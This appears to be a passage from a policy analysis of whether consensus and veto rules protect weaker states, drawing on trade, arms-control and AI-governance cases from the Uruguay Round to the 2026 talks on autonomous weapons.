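Maravia would vote against the bloc if anyone asked. But the AI powers raise their own payoff from 5 to 7 by going ahead without it, so they do. Maravia now gets 2 if it stays out and 3 if it joins, so it joins. Nobody has threatened it, but it is 2 worse off than at the start. It cannot bargain its way back to 5 either. Its membership raises the AI powers' payoff only from 7 to 8, so even if they handed over that whole gain, Maravia would end up with 4.

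A veto over the bloc in a UN body would protect Maravia's 5 only if the AI powers could not set up the bloc outside that body. If they got only 4 without Maravia, they would drop the plan once Maravia refused, even if it had no formal veto.

Gruber's main cases were European monetary union and the North American Free Trade Agreement. He argued that Mexico's government had been content without a free trade deal until Canada signed one with the United States in 1988, which threatened to draw investment away from Mexico. But nobody can observe how much a government valued a situation that no longer exists. Mexico's then president, Carlos Salinas, also wanted a treaty to protect his market reforms from his successors, and if that mattered enough to him, Mexico's government gained by joining. Richard Rosecrance, in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, praised Gruber's insight into why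 states join such institutions but disagreed with his explanation of why the institutions had become stronger and more numerous.

Being left out of an agreement does not always hurt a state. If the United States and China agreed to stop dangerous training runs, Maravia would be safer without signing anything, and its payoff outside the agreement might rise from 5 to 6.

### How the Uruguay Round ended

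Trade negotiators have worked by consensus for decades, so their record is a good test of whether a formal veto restrains strong states. Richard Steinberg's *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002) examines how consensus worked in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and its successor, the WTO. Steinberg, a law professor who had worked for the US Trade Representative, argues that if governments rely only on the rules, each can block a deal that would harm it, so the deals that pass help all of them by roughly similar amounts. If they also use power from outside the rules, such as a threat to close a market, a deal can win consensus and still leave some members worse off. He found that governments followed the rules when they opened trade rounds but used power when they closed them, which is when they write the binding law.

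The Uruguay Round, which ran from 1986 to 1994 and created the WTO, ended this way. Under the GATT of 1947, each member had to offer all the others its lowest tariffs, a duty called most-favoured-nation treatment. Most developing countries therefore benefited when rich countries cut tariffs, without having to open their own markets much. The United States and the European Community (EC), the forerunner of the EU, wanted developing countries to accept new rules on patents, services and investment. Many objected, and because the GATT worked by consensus, they could keep those rules out of it.

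In 1990, American officials devised a way round this, which they called "the power play". According to *The Decline of Global Trade Negotiations* (Steinberg, 2009), the United States and the EC would sign the GATT 1994, a legally separate agreement with the same substance as the GATT of 1947, and withdraw from the older one. Their promise of low tariffs would then cover only countries that accepted all the WTO's multilateral agreements, including several that most developing countries had already refused. A country that still refused would break no rule, but it would lose its guaranteed access to the world's two largest markets. SUNS (1990), a news service that followed the talks for developing countries, warned that October that these countries would have to accept harmful accords in return for "meagre short-term market access concessions", and nearly all of them eventually signed.

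The United States had also put pressure on individual countries. Beder's *Uruguay Round Negotiations* lists American trade retaliation against Brazil and South Korea before the round began, and later measures that cost Mexico, Thailand and India millions of dollars for refusing to change their patent laws. Beder is a critic of corporate influence and draws on other critics, but her account matches Steinberg's on the main point, that governments consented because refusing would have done them too much harm.

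The veto had given developing countries some leverage. In Montreal in December 1988, Argentina and four other Latin American countries held up agreement in every other area because the United States and the EC could not settle their differences over agriculture. According to SUNS (1988), neither the major powers nor the GATT's staff had taken Argentina's warnings seriously. The Latin Americans relied on the idea that the round was a "single undertaking", in which nothing was final until everything was. Two years later, the United States and the EC used the same idea against them.

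Developing countries also gained from the WTO. Under the old system, a government that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling, and the United States responded by punishing countries on its own judgment under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. The WTO took away the loser's power to block, which gave weaker states a court whose rulings Washington could not stop, at least until December 2019, when American objections to new judges left the appeals body unable to hear cases.

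Promises in trade deals have protected market access less well than Steinberg expected in 2009. He thought nobody could repeat the power play because the EC by then had preferential deals with about 40 countries and the United States with 15. Those deals contained their own most-favoured-nation promises, so the partners would keep their market access even if the two powers left the WTO. But in April 2025 the United States raised tariffs on most of the world, including free trade partners such as South Korea and Australia, without first leaving the WTO or those agreements.

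### Paying for votes

Strong states can also pay for agreement. In *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, Kuziemko and Werker (2006) studied American aid to developing countries that held one of the Security Council's ten temporary seats, which last two years and cannot be held twice in a row. Using data from 1946 to 2001, they compared each country's aid during its term with its aid in other years, allowing for regional trends and worldwide changes from year to year. Lasting differences between countries, such as Brazil sitting on the Council more often than Laos, therefore do not affect the comparison.

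On average, a country received 59 per cent more American aid while it was on the Council. The increase depended on how much the Council mattered at the time, which Kuziemko and Werker measured by counting articles about it in the *New York Times*. Aid rose by nearly 170 per cent in the third of years with the most articles, and essentially not at all in the third with the fewest. Aid also went up in the year a country was elected to the Council and fell back almost to its old level once the country had left. If membership had merely made donors more aware of a country's needs, the extra aid should have lasted longer.

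The average of 59 per cent falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, though the result for the busiest years meets it. Aid from UN agencies rose by 8 per cent on average, which could easily be chance. The study measured aid, not votes, so it cannot show that any country voted differently because of the money. The United States can also take aid away, as it did after Yemen refused to vote for the use of force against Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War.

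Temporary members have no veto, so these results suggest that a government with one should be able to charge more for its vote. A defender of the veto might find that encouraging, but extra aid to a government would not necessarily mean a better rule for its citizens. In an AI body where every state had a veto, American officials could offer chip licences to governments that let a text through. An AI power that disliked a text could also pay a poorer government to object to it, and so avoid the embarrassment of blocking it openly.

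Pressure need not involve a payment or a cut in aid. Focus on the Global South's *Power Politics in the WTO* (2003) uses accounts from ambassadors and officials at the WTO to argue that developing countries could do little more than "damage control". Focus is a campaign group and chose which accounts to print, but these diplomats formally had the right to block the decisions they complained about.

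### Moving to another forum

If pressure and payment fail, strong states can negotiate elsewhere. Rich countries did this in the trade talks of the 1970s, when they wrote codes among themselves on subjects such as subsidies and tried to limit the benefits to countries that signed. Lamp's *The Club Approach* quotes one developing country's complaint that this set a "precedent" for groups of countries to make their own agreements and then seek to bring them under the wider talks.

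Benvenisti and Downs (2007) argue in *The Empire's New Clothes* that strong states have good reason to prefer many narrow forums to one broad one. In a broad negotiation, weaker states can support one another across subjects, so a country worried about patents can back another's demands on farm trade and get help in return. If each subject has its own treaty and meetings, they have much less to exchange. Overlapping bodies are also hard to reorganize, and because nobody appears to have designed the fragmentation, strong states can avoid responsibility for it. Benvenisti and Downs accept that globalization produced some of it by accident.

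Different specialists already handle different parts of AI governance. Export officials deal with chips, engineers in technical committees draft standards, and government safety institutes compare methods of testing models. Valuable minerals will give a country with few engineers little influence in a meeting about model evaluations.

In *The Decay of Consent*, Krisch (2014) found that treaty law across international law's various fields was "increasingly sidelined through recourse to institutional lawmaking, informal forums, and unilateral action" (quoted in *From Contract to Status*, a reply to his article). Many lawyers had expected global problems to push states towards international bodies with majority voting. Krisch thought the move away from treaties left all but the most powerful states with less control. Competition law, one of the fields he discusses, shows how little a refusal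 may achieve. Weaker states helped to keep the subject out of the WTO's trade round in 2004, but American and European authorities went on applying their own competition laws to foreign companies whose conduct affected their markets.

Benvenisti and Downs replied in *Comment on Nico Krisch* that weaker states had less to lose than Krisch supposed, because consent had never much restrained strong states. They cite the legal scholar Joseph Weiler, who compared most states' consent to clicking "I Agree" on a software licence that one cannot realistically refuse. They suspect that openly bypassing consent may even protect weaker states better than hidden pressure does, because critics can then demand reasons and a hearing. The November 2026 chip rule only partly supports this, since the US government published its reasons but did not invite comments until the rule was in force.

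Weaker states can also negotiate in other forums. Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects that any new international order will come from middle powers, regional institutions, or networks of officials, companies and campaign groups. A group of African or Southeast Asian states could agree on its own rules for buying and testing AI systems without US or Chinese approval, but those rules would not give it a supply of chips.

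### What a refusal would stop in AI

AI powers have never put chip controls to a forum, so they do not need to leave one to impose them. The United States made the November rule under its own export law, and its dialogue with China includes only the two countries. The Emirates and Malaysia each settled terms with Washington separately, so they had no chance to trade support with each other.

Pax Silica, the American-led chip pact, began in December 2025 without India. India joined in February 2026 at a global AI summit it hosted in New Delhi, where governments from rich and poor countries discussed a voluntary declaration. Other governments could argue over the declaration's wording but had no say in the pact. If India had refused to join, the existing members could have carried on without it.

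India's decision to join Pax Silica may not be an example of go-it-alone power, though it resembles one. India wants investment in chip factories and supply chains that depend less on China, so its government may have preferred a world with Pax Silica to one without it. If so, India gained by joining. A poorer country that joined later to avoid losing investment to India would fit Gruber's theory better.

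Some AI measures depend on a weaker state's agreement. International inspectors cannot enter a data centre in Johor without Malaysia's permission, and a treaty that licenses training runs works badly if governments with large data centres stay out. But Malaysia doesn't need a veto over the treaty to keep inspectors out, and the United States could still make inspections a condition of future chip export licences.

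### The price of acting without consent

A defender of the veto can concede most of this and still argue that refusal makes it harder for an AI power to impose its rules. If weaker states block a text at the UN, the AI powers can follow its rules among themselves, but they cannot present them as general law. Judges in Nairobi and regulators in Jakarta have no duty to apply them. The rules are also less likely to become customary law that binds states that said nothing. The AI powers then have to enforce them country by country, with licences, payments and threats.

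Strong states seem to value general agreement. Steinberg asked why the United States and the EC kept the consensus rule when they could get round it. He concluded that they learn from objections raised under the rule what other governments will accept. The rule also lets them honour sovereign equality in form while power settles the outcome, which he called "organized hypocrisy". If strong states want the appearance of consent, weaker states can ask for something in exchange.

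The effect of refusing depends on how many weaker states refuse. Suppose the bloc in the earlier example is worth 8 to the AI powers if every weaker state joins, and each refusal reduces that by 1. One refusal would leave the AI powers with 7, which is still better than the 5 they have now. Four refusals would leave them with 4, so they would drop the plan, and the four states would keep the present arrangement, which they prefer. But a state that refuses while the others join ends up with only 2, so each of the four has to trust the other three to refuse as well.

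Steinberg describes how developing countries partly solved this problem in the WTO after 1995. They defended several demands as a package, so that a strong state could not win one country away from the coalition by conceding on a single subject. They blocked much of what the United States and the EC wanted, and both powers turned to bilateral and regional deals.

The loss of legal standing matters least when an AI power acts through its own export law, since American officials can refuse a chip licence without anyone else's approval. It matters more for rules for reporting accidents or testing models to a common standard, which work only if many governments apply them.

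### Sites, minerals, energy and markets

Some weaker states also control things that AI companies need. A government does not need a veto to deny building permits or block mineral exports, since it is regulating its own territory.

Hosting data centres gives a government influence mainly over local terms. Before construction, a company can compare countries and choose the one that asks for least. Once the company has paid for buildings and power lines, the government can demand more. The economist Raymond Vernon described this shift in the 1970s for foreign-owned mines and oil fields, and called it the obsolescing bargain. A data centre ties its owner down less than a mine does, because the chips are its most expensive part and the operator soon needs an export licence for new ones. A host government might win higher taxes or some computing time for its universities, but Malaysia's data-centre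 boom did not stop its trade minister from telling operators to obey the American rule.

Minerals look more promising, and a few countries dominate the mining of some of them. The Democratic Republic of the Congo produces most of the world's cobalt. When it suspended exports in February 2025 and later replaced the ban with quotas, the price more than doubled. However, cobalt goes mostly into batteries, and AI chips need very little of it. Processing often matters more than mining, and China refines most of the world's rare earths and produces nearly all its gallium, a metal used in some specialized chips. China's rare-earth controls of October 2025 helped bring about a truce with Washington, which makes them the strongest recent example of mineral leverage, but China is an AI power. A mining country could build its own refineries, as Indonesia did for nickel after it banned exports of the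 ore in 2020, but that takes years, and Chinese companies own many of the Indonesian plants.

Spare electricity is valuable because new data centres need so much of it. The Emirates has plenty of energy and money to invest, and it won a presumption of approval for its chip licences. This suggests that a state with such resources can change how an AI power applies its export rules, though the Emirates also had to satisfy the US government on security. Kenya, which is short of electricity, gains nothing from this bargain.

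A large market can make companies comply. In August 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court blocked the social network X, which had about twenty million users there, for defying court orders. Within six weeks X had complied, paid its fines and returned. If Maravia gave the same order, the company would probably leave. Brazil also found that the US government might take the company's side. In July 2025 President Trump announced a 50 per cent tariff on Brazilian goods, citing Brazilian orders against American social media companies as well as the prosecution of the former president, Jair Bolsonaro. Brazil did not give way, and its Supreme Court convicted Bolsonaro that September. In November, when food prices were a political problem in the US, Trump lifted the extra tariff on Brazilian coffee and beef.

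## Who blocks security agreements that most states want?

Consensus lets any participating state block an agreement. Developing countries made most of the well-known refusals in trade and climate talks, but in weapons talks the state that objects is often one of the best armed. In November 2026 Russia used the consensus rule to stop about a hundred governments from opening negotiations on binding rules for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. The United States also opposed binding rules.

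### The 2026 conference on autonomous weapons

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. It has separate protocols for weapons such as mines, incendiary bombs and blinding lasers, and each protocol binds only the states that accept it. The parties adopt new protocols by consensus.

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have discussed autonomous weapons for thirteen years. At the previous review conference, in 2021, Russia and the United States were already impeding binding limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*. The parties then told a group of government experts to work out possible measures. In 2023 they asked the group for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Automated Decision Research's *Over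 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) records that by September 2026 more than 70 states were willing to negotiate on the basis of the resulting draft.

The experts agreed on a final text that month, and Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described it as a first step towards treaty talks. The final text was weaker than the draft. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, American and Russian delegates spent about fifteen hours amending the draft and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike.

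Russia blocked the agenda as soon as the review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Its stated objection was to the European Union's right to speak as an observer. In Deen's *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026), the former nuclear-agency official Tariq Rauf says that many delegations do see the EU as disruptive and hypocritical, because it is outspoken on Ukraine and fairly quiet on Gaza. But Russia had also blocked the rules of procedure at the 2023 and 2024 annual meetings, according to the campaign Stop Killer Robots, so the EU's conduct is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

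Delegates worked informally for the rest of the week. They had come to review the convention but never did, and they shut campaigners and observers out of many discussions. On the last day Egypt, which has signed the convention but not ratified it, protested loudly that several states outside the convention could not take part. Russia's objection therefore delayed the decision and also kept some weaker states from being heard.

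Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a binding agreement. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that a clear majority supported a plan to finish a protocol by 2028, and that a dozen states wanted to finish it within a year. He works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but gives the most detailed account of how the text changed.

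By Thursday evening, objectors had put every operative part of the plan in square brackets, which mark wording that delegates have not agreed on. On Friday the majority began making concessions, first accepting a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to define, and later an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft on the screen contained a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, the draft had "elaborate" in place of "negotiate" and no longer included "prohibitions and restrictions".

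The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument. In 2028 they are to recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol, according to an explainer by Anews. The experts must agree on the text by consensus, and the parties must also reach consensus to adopt a protocol, so a government that dislikes binding rules has at least two more chances to block them. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, still called the mandate a "significant achievement" because it leaves a binding agreement possible. She has a point, since the parties had never before agreed to draft an instrument.

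### Who opposed binding rules

The press disagreed about how much blame the United States deserved. Løvold writes that the Americans and the Russians both gradually weakened the text and both got what they wanted. Diplomats who spoke to The Guardian, whose report RBC-Ukraine relays, accused the Russians of deliberate delay and bad faith but said the Americans were looking for wording that everyone could accept. In *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, campaigners blame both powers for blocking stronger language but say Russia was responsible for most of the obstruction that week.

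These accounts are compatible, because a government can oppose binding rules and still help to draft a weak compromise. The United States seems to have done both. It had suggested taking five years to agree on a mandate, according to RBC-Ukraine. But Russia's objections on the last night decided the wording. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) names Israel as another opponent of binding rules.

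RBC-Ukraine also lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement, though its report is second-hand. Other European and NATO members supported a protocol or were open to one. According to the same report, China did too, so the two main AI powers were not on the same side. China may give up little by supporting a protocol, because in a 2022 paper it proposed banning only weapons that combine several extreme features, such as being impossible to switch off once launched, and few armies would want such a weapon.

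### How large was the majority?

The figures for supporters range from 70 to 163 because they measure different things. The highest comes from an October 2026 vote on an autonomous weapons resolution in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes all 193 members. The Red Cross, quoted by Anews, says 163 states used that vote to call for negotiations on an instrument. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives the same number.

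This vote is easy to confuse with three earlier ones. In November 2025 the committee approved a similar resolution by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The full Assembly adopted it a month later by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the record of the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). The Assembly's 2024 vote was 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch (2024).

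At the Geneva conference, Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 states in favour of a treaty, and news agencies reported around 100. This is lower than the General Assembly's 163 partly because states such as Indonesia, Nigeria and Egypt vote in the Assembly but are not parties to the weapons convention. The rest of the gap is probably because an Assembly vote commits a government to little, so it can vote there for future negotiations and still prefer to delay them in Geneva.

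Under a two-thirds rule, 86 of the 128 parties would have been enough to open negotiations, so the majority would probably have won. A three-quarters rule would have required 96, and the result would have been too close to predict. The counts may include observers, since RBC-Ukraine names Iran, which is not a party, as a supporter.

### What the objection protected

Russia would not have had to join the protocol even if it had lost such a vote, just as India would not have had to join the investment pact it blocked at the WTO. Russia also did not need a veto to prevent another state from overpowering it in the negotiation.

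The veto protected Russia from the effects of a treaty among other states. Once a hundred states have agreed on what counts as an unlawful autonomous weapon, journalists and courts can use that definition to judge every state. Arms buyers may avoid the banned models, and the rule may eventually become customary law. Military powers have good reason to prevent this. Russia told the General Assembly's disarmament committee in 2023 that a resolution on autonomous weapons sought to undermine what states had built under the weapons convention, according to a UN release in the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). Russia can block a text by itself in Geneva, but it has only one of 193 votes in the Assembly.

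Consensus has a respectable defence in arms control. Rules on weapons achieve most when the states that have the weapons accept them, and those states might refuse to negotiate in a forum where others can outvote them. In 1995 the parties to the weapons convention agreed a protocol banning blinding lasers before any army had used them widely, and the United States, Russia and China all joined it. But blinding lasers were easy to give up because armies had other ways to do the same job. The only protocol since then, agreed in 2003, deals mainly with clearing unexploded munitions after a war and bans no weapon.

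### When the objector is the weaker side

Pakistan has used the consensus rule to block negotiations for longer than Russia has in these talks, and its security argument is more serious. It has done so in the Conference on Disarmament, a separate body of 65 states in Geneva that negotiates arms treaties. For decades, members have discussed a ban on producing fissile material, the highly enriched uranium and plutonium that nuclear weapons need. In May 2009 they agreed on a work programme that included negotiations on the ban. Pakistan then blocked the steps needed to carry it out and has prevented negotiations ever since.

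Pakistan's main objection is that a ban on producing new warhead material would leave existing stocks alone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that India has enough material for 300 warheads and Pakistan enough for 200. If both stop producing, India keeps its lead of 100 permanently. Pakistan therefore wants a treaty that also reduces stocks. India supports negotiations on a ban that covers future production only.

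Pakistan also objects to a 2008 decision by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, under American pressure, to exempt India from the group's usual conditions. The exemption let India buy foreign uranium for its power stations and, if it chose, save its own for weapons. Three small states, Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, resisted. Any of them could have vetoed the exemption under the group's consensus rule, which might have spared Pakistan this grievance, but they settled for a statement of India's non-proliferation promises.

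Pakistan's fear is reasonable, though open to dispute. Independent estimates in 2025 put India's arsenal at about 180 warheads and Pakistan's at about 170, but Pakistan worries more about how many India could build with plutonium from its civilian reactors. Without a treaty, India can also keep producing fissile material, so the veto preserves Pakistan's chance to catch up but doesn't ensure that it will.

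Pakistan is not the only cause of the deadlock. The Conference had achieved almost nothing for a decade before 2009, partly because members insisted on linking a fissile material treaty to talks on other subjects, such as weapons in space. According to a UN transcript, New Zealand has complained that the Conference requires consensus "even for procedural matters" and that some states use this rule to keep observers out.

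The General Assembly has twice set up an expert group to prepare for a treaty, with Pakistan casting the only vote against each time, but neither group could negotiate one. Other states could write the treaty elsewhere without Pakistan, but India would be unlikely to accept limits that its rival had refused. A ban that covered neither country would miss two of the states still adding to their stocks. Because the treaty depends on Pakistan's participation, Pakistan's refusal would still have much of its effect without a consensus rule.

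### Three objections to the Arms Trade Treaty

Iran, North Korea and Syria had less success in 2013. Governments had negotiated a treaty that bars states from exporting conventional arms they know will be used for genocide or certain other atrocities, and requires them to weigh the risk of other serious abuses. The United States had agreed to the talks in 2009 on condition that they run by consensus. The three states blocked consensus on the last day, 28 March.

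Iran and North Korea argued that the treaty let exporters judge importers and neglected importers' need to defend themselves, a complaint that chip importers would recognise. Syria objected that the treaty did not clearly forbid arming rebels, at a time when several governments were helping the rebels in its civil war. All three also had an interest in defeating the treaty, because Iran and North Korea were under UN arms restrictions that it would have reinforced, and Syria's army was attacking civilians with imported weapons.

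Mexico suggested adopting the text anyway, because the UN had no fixed definition of consensus. A Mexican chair had used a similar argument against Bolivia in the climate talks three years earlier. Bolivia had been alone, but this time Russia defended the consensus rule, and the conference ended without a treaty. Five days later, supporters put the same text to the General Assembly. More than 150 states voted for it, and only the three objectors voted against. China, India and Russia abstained.

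The treaty came into force in December 2014 and now has more than 110 parties. China joined in 2020. Russia never signed, and the United States signed but did not ratify, then announced in 2019 that it did not intend to become a party. The objectors delayed adoption by less than a week but could not stop the treaty, which was useful even without them.

Supporters were following a precedent from 1996, when India blocked the nuclear test ban treaty in the Conference on Disarmament and Australia took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority. But the treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, including India, Pakistan, North Korea and the United States, and not all 44 have done so. Going to the Assembly got around India's veto over adoption, but any of the 44 states can still stop the treaty from taking effect by not ratifying it.

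### American refusals without a veto

The United States can also keep common AI rules from covering most frontier development by declining to join them. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI. That autumn it voted against a General Assembly resolution on military AI, although it had supported a similar one in 2024. The resolution provided only for meetings to exchange views. American diplomats said it risked leading to a "global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The resolution passed, although Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia also voted against it.

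President Trump gave a similar answer in Shenzhen in November 2026, at the summit of APEC, a forum of 21 Pacific economies. He rejected global AI regulation and warned that rules could hamper innovation, while Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). Nobody had put a treaty to a vote, but a treaty without the United States would leave out many of the leading developers. If the fictional Maravia announced the same policy, other governments could carry on almost as before.

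Two days before the Geneva conference ended, Trump and Xi discussed one of its subjects, the use of AI in military decisions. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that a person should always take part in such decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). As he described it, the understanding covers launching "major" military operations. Under it, a commander could approve an operation and then let drones choose individual targets, the practice most states in Geneva wanted to regulate. Other governments had no part in the agreement and have no way to enforce it.

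| Measure | Who refused | Who wanted it | Stated reason | Way round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding rules on autonomous weapons, 2026 | Russia, with the United States, Israel and others also opposed | About 100 states | A dispute over the EU's speaking rights, and the view that existing law is enough | General Assembly or a separate treaty, neither yet tried |
| Fissile material treaty, since 2009 | Pakistan | Most UN members | India's larger potential stock | Expert groups without power to negotiate |
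| Arms Trade Treaty, 2013 | Iran, North Korea and Syria | More than 150 states | Exporters could judge importers, and rebels could still get arms | General Assembly vote |
| Cluster munitions talks, 2006 | The United States, Russia, China and others | Several dozen states | Existing law was enough | Separate treaty |
| Global AI regulation, 2025–26 | The United States, without using a veto | China and many other states, in various forms | Slower innovation and central control | Rules among willing states |

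### What the cluster munitions treaty gained and lost

A cluster munition scatters dozens or hundreds of small bombs over a wide area, and those that fail to explode can kill civilians years later. In November 2006 several military powers blocked negotiations on a ban within the weapons convention. Three months later Norway hosted willing governments in Oslo, where 46 of them agreed to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008. Their final conference, in Dublin, could have adopted the text by a two-thirds vote, so a government that objected needed support from others and could not block the text alone.

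Britain wanted to keep some of its cluster munitions but gave them up in the last days of the talks. In return, it and other American allies got a clause that lets members fight alongside countries that still use the weapons. In May 2008, 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans using, making, stockpiling and transferring the weapons. By the end of 2023, its members had destroyed all their declared stocks, nearly 180 million small bombs.

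The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Pakistan did not join the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Neither did Brazil, which makes cluster munitions and now leads the campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Russia has used cluster munitions heavily in Ukraine since 2022. Ukraine, also a non-member, has used them too, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in 2023. Lithuania left the convention in March 2025, citing the threat from Russia. The convention has therefore disarmed its members without protecting civilians in a war between non-members.

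In 2011 the powers that had stayed out of the treaty tried to write their own rules. The United States, with support from Russia, China and India, backed a new protocol to the weapons convention that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and allowed many newer ones. About fifty states objected that it would make legal what their treaty had just banned, and the proposal failed. In this case, consensus did protect a group of mostly smaller states from a rule that the military powers wanted. But the objectors were more than a third of the convention's parties, so they could probably have stopped the protocol under a two-thirds rule as well. The protocol would also have required the United States and others outside the stricter treaty to destroy many old weapons, and that requirement was lost when it failed.

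Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons may face the same choice. Rauf told Deen that they are increasingly prepared to leave the weapons convention if it remains blocked, but that much depends on what the experts produce by 2028. According to RBC-Ukraine, Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch argues that states can agree on a treaty in fifteen months. The cluster munitions talks took about that long from Oslo to Dublin.

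Autonomous weapons would be harder to ban in this way. Inspectors can count cluster bombs and watch soldiers destroy them, but a drone that a person flies today may choose its own targets after a software update. A treaty among willing states could still stop its members from buying or hosting such weapons, and it would give other governments a definition to adopt. It would appeal least to a country whose dangerous neighbour had not joined. RBC-Ukraine listed Ukraine among the countries that supported a protocol or were open to one, but Ukraine would have little reason to accept limits on its drones that Russia had refused.

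## How much could one refusal cost when the measure concerns dangerous AI?

When one government holds up a customs agreement, goods take longer to cross borders. But some researchers fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and a government that blocked a measure to prevent one would put everyone at risk. Requiring every state's agreement also gives many governments the chance to refuse.

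Suppose that each of the UN's 193 members independently has a 1 per cent chance of blocking an AI safety measure. If any one of them can block it, the measure has only about a 14 per cent chance of passing (0.99^193). If each government's chance of blocking is only 0.1 per cent, the measure's chance of passing rises to 82 per cent. But AI rules would need regular revision, and even at 0.1 per cent, the chance of passing ten revisions in a row would be only about one in seven.

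Real governments do not decide independently. They share grievances, so they tend to refuse the same proposals. Suppose that half of all measures draw no objections, while each state has a 2 per cent chance of blocking any of the others. Each state's average chance of blocking a measure is still 1 per cent, but now about 51 per cent of measures pass, because many refusals fall on measures that another state would have blocked anyway. Governments also react to one another. A government that dislikes a text may keep quiet if it expects another to take the blame for objecting. Some may also refuse measures they would otherwise have accepted, in the hope of a payment.

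Negotiators also change texts to meet objections, which is one reason consensus bodies adopt far more measures than the simple arithmetic predicts. But those changes may leave a measure with little effect. The calculation therefore doesn't reliably predict how often measures fail, though it does show how quickly small chances of refusal add up across 193 states.

### The bias towards the status quo

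In *Against Consent* (2012), the American law professor Guzman argues against requiring every state's agreement, partly because the requirement weakens texts. He also argues that it favours the existing arrangement, even if most states would gain from changing it.

Guzman borrows from economics the distinction between a Pareto improvement, which makes somebody better off and nobody worse off, and a Kaldor-Hicks improvement, in which the winners gain more than the losers lose. Suppose that a limit on risky training would be worth 50 to other states but would cost Maravia, the small fictional state from the earlier examples, 10 in lost data-centre business. The limit would be a Kaldor-Hicks improvement worth 40, but Maravia would refuse it because it isn't a Pareto improvement. The other states could get Maravia's consent by paying it more than 10. Guzman accepts that such payments would secure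 every worthwhile agreement if bargaining cost nothing, but its cost rises with the number of parties. Twenty-three states negotiated the original GATT trade agreement. By the time he wrote, the WTO had 153 members and had spent a decade on a round of negotiations without finishing it.

Guzman also answers the usual defences of consent. One is that states obey rules they have accepted. He replies that states often break these rules too, and that a rule can do good even if many ignore it, as the ban on war crimes does. Another is that consent makes rules legitimate. He replies that few people would call a national parliament more legitimate if every member had to approve every law. He takes most seriously the defence that consent keeps out rules that do more harm than good. He agrees that it does, but says it also blocks many rules that would have done more good than harm.

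The weakness of this argument is that a Kaldor-Hicks improvement can leave the losers uncompensated, and weaker states have reason to expect to be the losers. Guzman concedes that poor countries may have gained nothing by accepting the WTO's patent rules. His remedy is fairly mild. He wants states to give more weight to the non-binding standards of international organizations and courts, and does not propose letting a majority write treaties for everyone.

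Most governments now allow large training runs, so a unanimity rule protects the companies doing them. If states ever agreed to ban such runs, the rule would protect the ban, because any one state could block its repeal.

### Blocking a treaty and staying outside it

When one state refuses a new rule, the others can usually go ahead without it, though Guzman sometimes writes as if any state could stop any rule. He concedes the point indirectly in a footnote on OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, whose members' agreements harm many countries that never consented to them. The damage a refusal does therefore depends on whether the state can block the measure or only stay out of it, and on how much the measure needs that state to take part.

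The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions, shows how one state's refusal can block a treaty or weaken it. The protocol could take effect only once at least 55 states had ratified it, including industrialized countries responsible for 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States, with about 36 per cent, declined to ratify, the others could not reach 55 per cent without Russia, which had about 17 per cent. Russia alone could then have stopped the treaty, but it ratified, and the protocol took effect in 2005. However, the economist Scott Barrett, in his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), argues that without the United States the protocol could not materially reduce the concentration of greenhouse gases. The American refusal did not stop the treaty from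 taking effect, but it did more damage than a small state's veto would have done if the others could have worked around it.

Barrett classifies global public goods, which benefit every country whether or not it helped to supply them, by whose effort they require. One country or company is enough to develop a new vaccine, and the United States had enough to gain from a polio vaccine to develop one without waiting for others. Eradicating a disease takes every country, because the disease can spread again from any place where it survives. The task force's preface suggests that the eradication of smallpox may have depended on a lull in Sudan's civil war. Limiting climate change depends on the sum of all countries' efforts, and large emitters matter most. A journal review of Barrett's later book, *Why Cooperate?*, points out that these efforts can easily go ahead without small countries such as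 Monaco and Montenegro.

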